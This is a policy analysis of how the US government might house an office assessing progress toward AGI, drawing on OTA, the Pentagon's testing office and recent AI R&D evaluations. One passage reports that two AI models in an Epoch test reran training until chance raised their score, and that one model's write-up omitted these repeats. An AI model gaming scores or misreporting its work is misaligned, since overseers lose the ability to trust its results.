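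High pay does not seem to be the main explanation. In an advertisement on the job board Jobijoba, the institute offered up to £145,000 (roughly $190,000), slightly less than the top of CAISI's range. More than half of that was a "technical talent allowance" of £76,230 on top of an ordinary civil service salary. But AI companies tend to pay less in London than in San Francisco, so the institute has lower salaries to compete with.

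The AI Security Institute's *Careers* page also advertises access to several frontier models before release, plenty of computing power, and opportunities to publish. The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, and not every job requires vetting. A Brazilian researcher could start on open work and would usually qualify for the standard clearance after two years in Britain. The highest clearance usually requires ten years' residence, so foreign staff gain access to the most secret material slowly, if at all.

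Exemptions from normal civil service rules probably helped. The same department also runs an AI incubator, which had only 46 of its promised 70 employees, according to the technology news site Fudzilla. The department blamed slow recruitment. Recent job advertisements had drawn nearly 250 applications, so a lack of interest probably didn't cause the shortfall.

A US office could copy some of this easily.

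| British practice | Could a US office copy it? |
|---|---|
| Vetting only for jobs that need it | Yes, if the office kept its open and secret work apart |
| Two equal leaders, one for research and one for policy, security and operations | Yes |
| An allowance larger than the basic salary | Only with special pay authority, or in a contractor-run center (FFRDC) |
| Visas for foreign researchers | More easily in an FFRDC, whose staff are not federal employees |
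| Early access to models and freedom to publish | CAISSI has the access, but the White House has halted some of its reports |

Money would be less of a problem for an assessment office than for a testing center. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI's full list of tasks would cost up to $84 million, close to the British budget. Only $3.5 million of that was for bringing frontier AI expertise into government.

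Britain's AI Security Institute is an imperfect example because it mainly evaluates models and has lost senior people. It has advertised for a scientist in "Strategic Awareness", a title that suggests something closer to long-range assessment (AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*). But its careers page identifies Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as a former research director, and such turnover would hurt a long-range office more than a testing center.

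### A cleared core and an open staff

An office could give clearances to a few analysts and leave everyone else free to publish. The uncleared staff might estimate from public tests that China is eight months behind. The cleared analysts would compare that estimate with secret reporting on chips and send the President a corrected figure.

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed something similar for the Commerce Department, an FFRDC that would do mostly unclassified work but have some staff cleared for classified work. It would mainly work on testing and standards, but would also help assess international competition in AI. A small version would employ dozens of people and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Recent FFRDCs have taken about 18 months to set up, which is a long time in AI. CAISI has a looser arrangement, with guest researchers and nonprofit partners, according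 to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*.

The national laboratories have combined secret and open science for decades, so the arrangement can last. But it is harder when cleared and uncleared staff work on the same forecast. If the cleared analysts cut an estimate from eight months to four, their uncleared colleagues can't check the reason. The analysts could partly solve this by passing on a changed assumption without its source, for example by asking the open staff to redo the estimate with twice as many chips, but sometimes the assumption itself would reveal too much.

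The NSA has tried bringing in company experts. Anthropic engineers with security clearances now work with the agency on testing and protecting commercial models, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). This gives the agency up-to-date expertise, but the expertise comes from a company whose models it has to judge.

### Two versions of one report

Publishing an open version of a secret report lets outsiders check at least some of its reasoning. ONA's 2016 robotics study led to a public one, and NSPM-11 combines a public text with a classified annex. The memorandum also orders standard methods for testing AI, written at suitable levels of secrecy and published "where appropriate", so officials could decide never to publish them.

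A public version can also mislead. In October 2002 the CIA published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, based largely on the secret estimate. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the public paper had dropped many of the estimate's doubts and dissents, so readers thought the agencies were surer than they were. An AGI office could avoid this by giving the same likelihoods and confidence levels in both versions and saying publicly when its analysts disagreed. It could usually do this even when it had to keep the reasons for a judgment secret.

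### Borrowing people from industry

Temporary appointments bring in people whose knowledge is current. The Tech Force plans to hire about four times as many fellows a year as the Biden administration's AI hiring drive, which brought in about 250 people in its first year. The Pentagon has its own branch of the program, War Force (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*). Most of the listed Tech Force projects involve modernizing government computer systems, so the program's success would be little evidence of whether fellows can do long-range assessment.

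Large fellowship programs don't always go as planned. About half the finalists in the last ten years of an older program, the Presidential Management Fellows, never got a federal job. Agencies had to pay an $8,000 fee for each finalist they hired, and slow hiring may have driven some finalists away. Under Tech Force, agencies also have to pay for their own fellows.

Conflicts of interest are a more serious problem for an assessment office. Fellows from partner companies must take unpaid leave or resign, but the program expects them to keep shares they have not yet fully earned. Suppose a fellow from Nvidia helped assess whether chip sales to China were shrinking the American lead. A finding in favor of tighter limits could reduce the value of the fellow's shares. A model tester with shares in one developer can work on another developer's models, but an assessor has to study the whole industry.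 Ethics rules might therefore keep the fellow out of much of the office's work.

The Army has gone further with Detachment 201, a reserve unit in which technology executives serve as lieutenant colonels and advise senior officers. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit had seven members by June 2026, including the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. The unit shows that senior people will serve part-time, but some of their companies hold large defense contracts.

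### The Strategic Reserve

NSPM-11 gave the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) 120 days, or until early October 2026, to start setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. The Institute for Law & AI had proposed a similar corps seven months earlier. Members of the proposed corps would get clearances in advance, train together, and have pay and job protection like those of military reservists.

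The best evidence of OPM's plans is a draft recruitment website that it published by mistake on December 1 and quickly took down (Wolfram 2026, *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*). Volunteers would keep their jobs and advise the Pentagon in emergencies. They would have to be US citizens with clearances, and would probably become special government employees, who normally work for the government no more than 130 days a year. They could not advise on matters involving their own employers. OPM was still working out the conflict-of-interest rules.

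No emergency has tested the reserve yet. It could be useful if a company announced that it had AGI and officials needed experts to judge the claim within days. But if the company were OpenAI, its own engineers would have to recuse themselves, and OpenAI might refuse to show its secrets to reservists from Google or Anthropic. OpenAI would accept university researchers more readily, though fewer of them have trained a frontier model.

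The reserve is a poor substitute for permanent analysts. Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Federation of American Scientists called outside advisers a "band aid" and argued that agencies need skilled staff of their own. Reservists called in for one emergency also would not have followed the company's earlier results.

### How to find out

Congress could pay for a comparison of three teams. The first would have clearances but little experience of frontier AI, the second would have leading researchers but only public information, and the third would have both clearances and leading researchers. Each would answer the same 20 or so questions, such as how far the best Chinese model will trail the best American one in January 2028. If the third team did no better than the second, classified information would be adding little, and if it did no better than the first, frontier expertise would matter less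 than its supporters think.

The DNI could get a partial answer much sooner by comparing CAISI's published estimate of an eight-month Chinese lag with the intelligence available at the time. If secret reporting would have changed the estimate by only a few weeks, an open office could probably do much of the routine tracking. A much larger change would strengthen the case for a core staff with security clearances.

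CAISI and the Tech Force could also record why candidates turn down jobs. If most cite pay, relaxing the secrecy rules would not help much. If most cite clearances or limits on publishing, it would be more useful to have an outer staff who work without clearances and can publish. The records would miss non-citizens who never applied, so someone would also have to survey researchers at AI companies.

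OPM could test the reserve by calling up ten members without notice and counting the days until five of them are in a secure room reading the relevant intelligence.

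## Whether nearness to power costs independence

Suppose an AGI assessment office finds that chip sales the President approved last month will cut the American lead over China from 14 months to six. If the office is in the White House, its director could tell the President that afternoon, but the President's staff could also ask for a softer finding or close the office with a memo. The director of an office far from the White House could publish the finding, but the officials in charge of chip sales could ignore it.

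Recent events support both sides of this dispute. The Office of Net Assessment's work mattered because its director could reach the Secretary of Defense, but a Secretary also closed the office without asking Congress. The Director of National Intelligence ended the National Intelligence Council's long-range staff in much the same way. Officials at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation now report informally to the White House, which could make the White House more likely to listen to them or make them more cautious.

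Two other offices are better evidence because Congress gave both legal protection. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) worked for Congress, well away from the President, and lost its funding in 1995. The Pentagon's weapons-testing office works close to the Secretary of Defense and still exists, but in 2025 the Secretary cut about three-quarters of its civilian posts.

### How OTA worked

Congress created OTA in 1972 because its committees often had to judge a program on the word of the scientists who had proposed it. Representative Chuck Mosher complained that members were "constantly outmanned and outgunned" by the executive agencies' experts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

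Six senators and six representatives, half from each party, sat on OTA's board. The board chose the director for up to six years and could remove the director sooner. Staff began a study only when a committee chair or the board asked for one, or when the director proposed one after consulting the board. Federal agencies had to give OTA the information it requested, and the board could issue subpoenas.

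OTA's reports set out options without recommending one. Members of Congress on opposite sides of an issue could cite the same report, according to Bunk's *Tech Policy Could Be Smarter and Less Partisan*. OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies. In its last full year it received $21.3 million, or about $33 million in 2019 dollars.

### The quarrel over missile defense

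In April 1984 OTA published a paper on President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shield the country from Soviet missiles. Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became Secretary of Defense, wrote the paper and concluded that a perfect or near-perfect defense was too remote a prospect to be the basis of national policy. The Pentagon formally asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors", according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reassessing the Office of Technology*. Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, asked the Senate Ethics Committee to review OTA.

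OTA's director, Jack Gibbons, had three analysts check the paper. They praised it and advised him not to withdraw it, and he kept it in circulation. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, complained that the three were "unsympathetic to strategic defense" and that experts at Los Alamos had questioned the paper's accuracy. Gibbons would have had a stronger defense if he had picked at least one supporter of the program. Still, the Pentagon could only ask OTA to withdraw the paper, whereas the Secretary could have ordered its withdrawal if Carter had written it for an office inside the Pentagon.

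OTA continued to study missile defense, and in 1988 it warned that the system's software might fail catastrophically when first used in a war. That year Senator Jesse Helms, a North Carolina Republican, called OTA's work on the subject "both pernicious and distorted".

### How OTA lost its money

The most frequent complaint about OTA was that it was slow. Several participants in a 2018 workshop at Georgetown University said its reports could take 18 months or more, partly because the outside review was thorough. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said reports too often arrived well after Congress had decided. OTA's defenders replied that its staff also gave briefings, testimony and short memos while the long studies were under way.

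Critics also accused OTA of duplicating other agencies' work. In 1995 Representative Ron Packard, a California Republican who led the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, argued that the Congressional Research Service and the GAO could do the same studies, though he admitted that OTA had "done a good job". Later events suggest he was wrong about duplication. The GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and 2019, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 studies and papers a year, though many were short.

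Politics also contributed to OTA's closure. Republicans had just won the House for the first time in 40 years and wanted to shrink the government. Bruce Bartlett, who had worked for Reagan, argued that Speaker Newt Gingrich got rid of expert bodies because their staff could recognize a bad idea (Mika 2012, *Gingrich Said To Be Pro-Science but Anti-Expertise*). The missile defense reports had probably lost OTA some Republican support. But seven years had passed since the 1988 study, so the change of majority and the wish to save $22 million a year are more likely explanations for the closure.

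Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, tried to save OTA by moving it into the Congressional Research Service with 50 fewer jobs and a budget of $15 million a year. The House adopted an amendment to transfer OTA's functions, but the Senate's spending committee objected that the merger would harm the research service. The transfer never became law, and OTA closed on September 29, 1995.

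The bipartisan board was weakest when OTA most needed it. The House never formally appointed its members to the board for the new Congress, so only senators were serving when the House voted to end OTA's funding.

Congress has never repealed the law that created OTA. The law still provides for a board that can demand documents, perhaps even from AI developers. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final budget included no money for it.

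### The weapons-testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after weapons such as the M16 rifle had failed in combat. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026). DOT&E checks whether weapons work in realistic combat conditions, which is closer to model evaluation than to long-range assessment. But its staff may have to give the Secretary bad news about something he wants, as an AGI office's staff might.

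*Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the office's statute in the U.S. Code, gives the director strong protections. The director can take views directly to the Secretary without anyone's approval and can see any Pentagon record the job requires. The annual report goes to Congress and the Secretary at the same time, so the Secretary has no formal chance to rewrite it first. The director has no fixed term, but a President who fires the director must tell Congress why. The statute provides for "sufficient professional staff" but doesn't give a number.

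On May 27, 2025, eleven weeks after he ordered ONA closed, Hegseth signed a memo to shrink the Pentagon's operational testing office. The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) said a review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that got in the way of fielding weapons quickly. Hegseth expected to save $300 million a year. The memo cut the office from 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office's budget fell by almost 80%.

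GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some of the office's processes but left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Some had to assess weapons outside their expertise. The office also lost the senior civilian deputies who had provided continuity between directors, and it had trouble getting test data for about two months after work stopped on a support contract. The number of weapons programs it oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, though some of the missing programs had merged or ended.

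None of these sources reports that Hegseth changed a finding. He could weaken the office's findings without editing a report, because testers who are short of time and expertise will miss more faults.

Congress responded in December 2025 with two new rules, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The Secretary must request enough money for the office to do its job. Until September 30, 2027, he may not shrink seven named programs unless he sends Congress a plan and waits 30 days. One of the seven, the Cyber Assessment Program, had dropped from 10 posts to five but was back to nine by January 2026. The whole office had recovered to 45 posts. Some of those posts may have returned before the law passed, so this is only weak evidence that naming a program protects it.

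Congress had less success getting information. It gave the office 60 days to report on how the cuts had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) was due on January 31 but is dated March.

On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of annual reports from its public website. According to Terrill, a Pentagon official said foreign adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of American weaknesses from the reports. The worry is reasonable because AI is good at combining scattered facts, but the reports were unclassified and foreign governments had had years to copy them. POGO, a watchdog group, found that the files themselves were still on the website on August 17. It argues that the removal appears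 to break federal law, including a requirement that the Pentagon make its reports to Congress public.

Congress had won a similar dispute a few years earlier. Lawmakers objected when the office gave Congress a restricted report with details it had left out of the public one. In December 2022 Congress required a version with no restrictions on sharing, and the office went back to a single public report, according to Inside Defense. A reporting requirement can therefore work, but it depends on officials' willingness to obey it.

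### What the protections were worth

Hegseth cut the Office of Net Assessment (ONA) and the weapons-testing office in the same spring. ONA was established by a Pentagon directive, so he could order the whole office closed. The weapons-testing office was established by statute, and it kept 30 posts. The comparison is rough because the two offices did different work, but it suggests that a statute protects an office from closure better than from staff cuts.

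| Protection | OTA | Weapons-testing office | Which homes could have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding law | Still in force, but the office closed | The office survived with about a quarter of its civilian posts | All five, if Congress passed one |
| Separate budget line | Congress cut it to zero | The President must list it separately, but the budget still fell by almost 80% | All five, though the intelligence agencies' line would probably be classified |
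| Fixed term for the director | Up to six years, unless the board ended it early | None | Strongest in a new body under Congress; a President could probably still fire a director in the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies or CAISSI; a laboratory director works for a contractor |
| Duty to report to Congress | Reports went to the committees that asked for them | The 2025 report was late, and the office took down the links to older ones | All five; the Pentagon's AI steering committee already has one, and the laboratories have one for nuclear weapons |

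A budget line mainly makes a cut to an office's funding visible. It would help an AGI office most against a Secretary who wanted to spend its money on something else, and least against a Congress that wanted to save it.

Neither case is a good test of whether a fixed term protects a director, because OTA was closed altogether and the testers' director has no fixed term. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but President Trump fired James Comey less than four years into his. The head of the GAO serves for 15 years, and only Congress can remove him. An AGI office with the same arrangement would have a very secure director, but it would be far from the President and might struggle to get intelligence reports.

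Precise wording in the law seems to help. In practice, "sufficient" staff meant 30 people, and Hegseth aimed his cuts at functions the law did not mention. A law for an AGI office could instead require at least 15 full-time analysts and a public report by a fixed date, and list long-range forecasting among the office's duties. A Secretary could still leave posts empty, but Congress could easily check how many were vacant.

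Congress can also weaken its own protections. In 1993 it deleted a requirement that the chief tester report directly to the Secretary. A year later it gave the tester the right to communicate views directly to the Secretary, which is a weaker guarantee.

### When an insulated office drifts

A well-protected office can become less useful. If nobody can close it or hurry it, its staff may spend years on questions that interest them while officials decide without their help. Some of OTA's critics said it concentrated on long-range studies and neglected what committees needed. Hegseth similarly argued that the testers' extra work was delaying weapons that troops needed.

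The danger is greater with AI. An 18-month study of AI's mathematical ability that began in March 2025 would have come out in September 2026. By then AI had far surpassed even Todd's forecast for the FrontierMath test.

Moving the office closer to power would not necessarily make its studies faster or more widely read. Congressional committee chairs could request the studies they wanted from the Office of Technology Assessment, but it was still slow. The Office of Net Assessment was close to the Secretary of Defense, but only one or two people ever read some of its studies.

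A better solution might be to let officials choose many of the questions and deadlines, while the director controls the answers. The President could ask how long China could train large models without imported chips, and get four pages in two weeks and a full study in six months. The director would also need staff time for questions officials hadn't asked. Otherwise officials could steer the office through their choice of questions, for example by asking what new safety rules would cost American companies but not how much harm an accident would do.

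### What would settle the dispute

Congress could set up two small teams for two years, one in the White House and one in the GAO, with the same access to intelligence. Each would answer the same 40 forecasting questions about the effects of the President's policies and seal copies of its forecasts so that nobody could change them later. Independent forecasters should be too hopeful about those policies about as often as they are too gloomy. If the questions were unrelated, 30 or more of the White House team's 40 errors would favor the President's policies by chance only about once in 900 trials. Forecasts about AI are often wrong in the same direction, so the real evidence would be weaker, but a clear difference between the teams would still be informative.

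In the same trial, officials could record when they received each forecast and whether it changed a decision. If the GAO team's forecasts were more accurate but usually arrived after the decision, the team's independence would have been of little use to the President.

The GAO could also compare CAISSI's drafts with its published reports, both before and after its officials began reporting to the White House. It should count reports that were never published too, since an office under pressure may stop publishing bad news.

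The next annual report from the Pentagon's weapons testers and the first report from its AI steering committee are both due on January 31, 2027. If both are published on time, that will be some evidence that a legal deadline for reporting is more valuable than it seemed in 2026.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, have asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether defense companies or the military services helped choose which weapons the testers would stop overseeing. If they did, an AGI office near the Secretary would need protection from AI developers as well as from politicians.

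## One office or several: a worked comparison

A president could ask any of the five candidates whether AI will do most of the research at a leading American developer by December 2028, and how that would affect the balance between the United States and China. The intelligence agencies score slightly higher than the others on their ability to answer, but CAISSI or the national laboratories score higher when the weights change. A split design, in which several offices collect information and one assesses it, does better than any single candidate only if little is lost when the offices pass information on.

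### What "most of the research" means

An assessor would first have to define "most" of AI research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Using that list, an assessor could say that AI does most of the research once it handles the tasks that took over half of researchers' time in 2025 and people don't have to redo its work.

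Research might not become much faster at that point, because people would still do the rest of the work at their old speed. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people did, research as a whole goes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. If AI does 60% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, research would go only 2.5 times as fast. The formula applies only if AI does the same work people would have done. A company that used thousands of AI copies to try experiments nobody had time for might speed up research more, if it had enough chips.

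### What anyone can find out

Epoch AI also ran one of the most relevant public tests, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). Epoch picked a training technique that human researchers had recently published, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own mistakes. It then asked two models that had never seen the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, to invent a technique as good. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that train AI, and no internet access. Each had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and interpret the results.

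On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gains. But its method slowed training down, and in a fairer comparison over similar amounts of time, it achieved only 15%. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance gave them a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as done "purely to fish for better checkpoints", while Sol's write-up omitted them. People would have to check all such work, which would use up some of the time AI saved.

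Newer models did better, but they had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, and they still fell short of its results. Fable 5 also fell short when the researchers gave it the paper. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though progress has been exceptionally fast.

One technique is a small sample, but *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* supports the same conclusion. It describes two case studies in which agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected the results.

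AI does better on narrower tasks. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. Those who worked with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with an older model, Opus 4.6. An assessor could follow the trend by repeating one test on every new model. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs of a single task by 18 models, with some runs lasting eight days. But such tests may become less informative, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

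### What access adds

METR studied Anthropic from the inside for 11 weeks, ending in October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports their conclusion that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate. Their main measure gave 1.9 times, or 1.4 when they included other developers' models. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

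METR's finding is compatible with Epoch's, because AI can double the pace of research by doing the programming and running the experiments even if people still have most of the good ideas. But an official who had read only Epoch's results might have thought the question could wait.

The public cannot check most of METR's reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster.

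*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the risk report Anthropic wrote in August. The company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its central estimate in the private version was just under 2, and it considered more than 2 plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that models from July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

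Forecasts based on companies' announcements could therefore be late. FutureSearch, for example, gave a roughly 30% chance that Google DeepMind will report crossing such a threshold by late 2027. That is a forecast of what the company will report, which may differ from what its models can do.

### What a faster developer would do to the lead

CAISI's spring tests put China about eight months behind. If that is still right, and progress is measured in months at the old pace, we can put the best American model at 0 and the best Chinese one at −8. If only the American pace doubles, a year later the American model is at 24 and the Chinese one at 4. The gap has grown from 8 to 20, but a test like CAISI's would show a lag of only ten months, because the best American model was at 4 ten months earlier.

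| Over the next year | Gap, in months of progress at the old pace | Lag that a test would report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country speeds up | 8 | 8 months |
| Only the United States doubles its pace | 20 | 10 months |
| Both double their pace | 8 | 4 months |

An official who saw only the reported lag would hardly notice the US pulling ahead in the second row, and would think China was catching up in the third. To know which row applied, an assessor would need developer data on America's pace and intelligence on China's.

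The model is crude. METR's estimate covers one company, whose speed-up began before CAISI's tests, and a lead in research does not translate directly into military strength.

### How each candidate would answer

| Candidate | Who would do the work | What they could see | What they would miss | Who would read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | A dozen analysts like ONA's, working for the steering committee | Secret reporting on China; US war plans | How the company does its research | The Secretary of Defense and Congress |
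| Intelligence agencies | The National Intelligence Council, with help from the NSA's testers | China's hidden projects and chip supplies; American models' hacking ability | The American pace, unless companies volunteer it | The President and most departments |
| CAISSI | Model testers, plus forecasters if Congress paid for them | American models, some unreleased; published Chinese models | Secret Chinese projects; American training plans | The Commerce Secretary and two White House advisers |
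| National laboratories | Computer scientists, with a rival laboratory checking their work | Results of their own experiments; electricity supply | Company plans; Chinese leaders' intentions | The Secretary of Energy |
| New body | New recruits and borrowed staff | Whatever other offices shared | Most developer data, at least at first | The President, while interested |

CAISI would probably give the best answer about the American company, and the intelligence agencies the best one about China. The laboratories could repeat Epoch's test on a larger scale. A supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs could supply 3,000 GPU-hours in 18 minutes, so their staff could try dozens of techniques instead of one. The Pentagon's analysts would be best at judging what a longer lead would mean in a war over Taiwan, but they would need someone else to estimate how long the lead is.

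### Scoring the candidates

The scores below are this reference's illustration, not measurements. A 0 means the office would start with nothing, and a 4 means it would do about as well as any government office could. The score for classification covers both handling secrets and publishing.

| Candidate | Developer data | Technical staff | Classification | Policy reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 1: companies need not tell the steering committee anything | 1: its AI oversight office had filled three of 10 jobs | 3: sees secrets and owes Congress a public report, but clearances are slow | 2: strong inside the department, uncertain elsewhere |
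| Intelligence agencies | 2: early access to some models, mainly to test hacking | 2: many mathematicians, but the long-range forecasters have gone | 3: the best secret sources, but little publishing | 4: regular briefings for the President |
| CAISSI | 3: testing agreements with five developers | 3: excellent testers, but few of them | 2: can test in classified settings, but the White House has halted some reports | 2: an informal link to the White House |
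| National laboratories | 2: deep knowledge of nuclear risks, little of company plans | 3: thousands of scientists, but few who have trained frontier models | 4: long experience of both secret and open science | 1: findings go mainly to the Secretary of Energy |
| New body | 0: no agreements with developers | 1: no staff yet, but free to hire the right mix | 1: no secure rooms or cleared staff yet | 4: direct access to the President, if it joined the Super Intelligence Force |

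A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight that reflects the test's importance, then adds the results. A weakest-link score is the lowest of the four scores. The next table lists the weights for data, staff, classification and reach, in that order.

| Rule | Pentagon | Intelligence agencies | CAISSI | National laboratories | New body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (25/25/25/25) | 1.75 | 2.75 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
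| Data matters most (40/30/20/10) | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.9 |
| Classification matters most (20/30/40/10) | 1.9 | 2.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| Reach matters most (20/20/20/40) | 1.8 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Any of three candidates can come first, depending on the weights. On these scores, CAISSI ranks above the intelligence agencies whenever twice the weight on classification plus three times the weight on reach is less than 100%. If classification has a weight of 25%, for example, CAISSI ranks higher only if reach has a weight below about 17%.

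The rules disagree most about the laboratories, which have the highest weighted sum when classification gets the most weight but a weakest-link score of only 1. A weighted sum lets their secure buildings make up for their poor reach, which would be a mistake if their forecast never got to the officials who control chip exports. The weighted sum is fairer for other gaps, such as a lack of data on a company's computing, which an office could partly make up for with staff who knew how to estimate the figures from outside.

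The weakest-link score also doesn't distinguish temporary weaknesses from permanent ones. A new body that scores 0 for data might score 2 within months if the President ordered CAISI to share its results and the companies agreed.

Small changes in the scores can also change the ranking. If the intelligence agencies got 1 for staff, because few of their experts can judge an AI research program, they would tie with CAISSI and the laboratories under equal weights. CAISSI alone would then have the best weakest-link score. As they are now, neither the Pentagon nor the new body comes first under any of these rules.

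### Scoring a split design

In a split design, CAISSI would deal with American developers, the intelligence agencies would study China, and the laboratories would run experiments. One small office would assess their findings. It could sit under the Director of National Intelligence or the Super Intelligence Force, since it would score 4 for reach in either place. If the other organizations passed everything on to it perfectly, the design would get the best available score on every test: 3 for data, 3 for staff, 4 for classification and 4 for reach.

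Some of that would be lost in practice. A developer's terms might forbid CAISI from sharing a result with forecasters, or a two-page summary might omit a tester's doubts. Borrowed experts would go back to their own agencies whenever a new model needed testing. Each agency could also object to parts of the public version. The next table subtracts the same loss from data, staff and classification. It subtracts nothing from reach because the assessing office would send its own reports to the President.

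| Points lost on each of the three tests | Average, with equal weights | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 3 |
| Half a point | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| One point | 2.75 | 2 |
| One and a half points | 2.4 | 1.5 |

With equal weights, the split design ties with the intelligence agencies working alone if it loses one point on each test. The limit is lower under some other weights. The split design must lose less than two-thirds of a point per test to beat CAISI when data has the most weight, and less than about 0.56 points to beat the laboratories when classification does.

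The assessing office's location matters most if cooperation breaks down. The office would still have the intelligence agencies' own sources if it were under the DNI, but it would have little except incident reports if it were under the Super Intelligence Force.

### The precedent of NSM-25

The government has already tried dividing one part of this work, model evaluation, among agencies. The Biden administration's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), known as NSM-25, made the Commerce Department's center the main contact for developers. The center was to lead unclassified testing, including tests of whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. The NSA was to run classified tests of hacking ability, and the Energy Department was to test for nuclear and radiological dangers.

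NSM-25 also required every agency that tested a model to share the results with the center within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. The center and the Energy Department each had to report to the President at least once a year. Their first reports were due in July 2025, six months after President Trump took office, and it is unclear whether either delivered one.

Four weeks after Biden signed the memorandum, the center set up a task force called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the first members included the Pentagon, the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. They planned to develop tests and assess risks together.

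TRAINS outlasted the change of president and had participants from more than 10 agencies by May 2026. Outsiders know little about what it produced. In May NIST said the task force's members gave regular feedback, but it did not mention a joint assessment.

NSM-25 also came close to ordering the other half of the worked question. It directed the President's economic advisers to compare the American AI industry's strengths, including chips, capital, skilled workers and electricity, with those of its competitors. But although it divided up the work of collecting evidence, it did not assign anyone to combine that study with the test results and the intelligence on China.

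Trump rescinded NSM-25 in June 2026, after 19 months.

| Under NSM-25 | Since NSPM-11 |
|---|---|
| Commerce is the main contact for developers | NSPM-11 gives Commerce no task, but Secretary Lutnick had separately given its center the same role, and its testing agreements continue |
| The NSA runs classified hacking tests | Kept, with a larger role under Executive Order 14409 |
| Energy tests for nuclear dangers and reports yearly to the President | No such order in the public text |
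| Agencies share test results with Commerce within 30 days | No such rule in the public text |
| TRAINS brings the testers together | NSPM-11 doesn't mention it, and its current status is unclear |

The government therefore kept most of the testing, but agencies no longer have to share the results. Commerce can still ask other agencies for their results, and TRAINS could continue without a presidential order, but an agency that doesn't want to share can now refuse more easily.

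### For and against splitting the work

The best argument for a split design is that it fits what each office already does well. Developers could keep working with testers they know, and the NSA would not have to judge how dangerous its own suppliers' models were becoming. The assessing office could also notice and investigate disagreements among its sources about how far behind China was.

The main argument against it is that the collectors have different interests. Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) contrasts the Commerce Department, which worries about advanced models leaking to rivals, with the NSA, which values the models' capabilities. In June 2026 Commerce restricted Anthropic's newest models while the NSA kept using an earlier one. The two agencies would have reasons to emphasize different facts about the same company, and an assessor with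 no sources of its own would find it hard to tell when they were doing so.

Splitting the work between offices also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad forecast. If the assessors wrongly predicted that a company would take five years to automate its research, they could blame the testers, and the testers could say that nobody had asked them about research. A single office couldn't shift the blame this way, but there might be nobody outside it to correct its mistakes.

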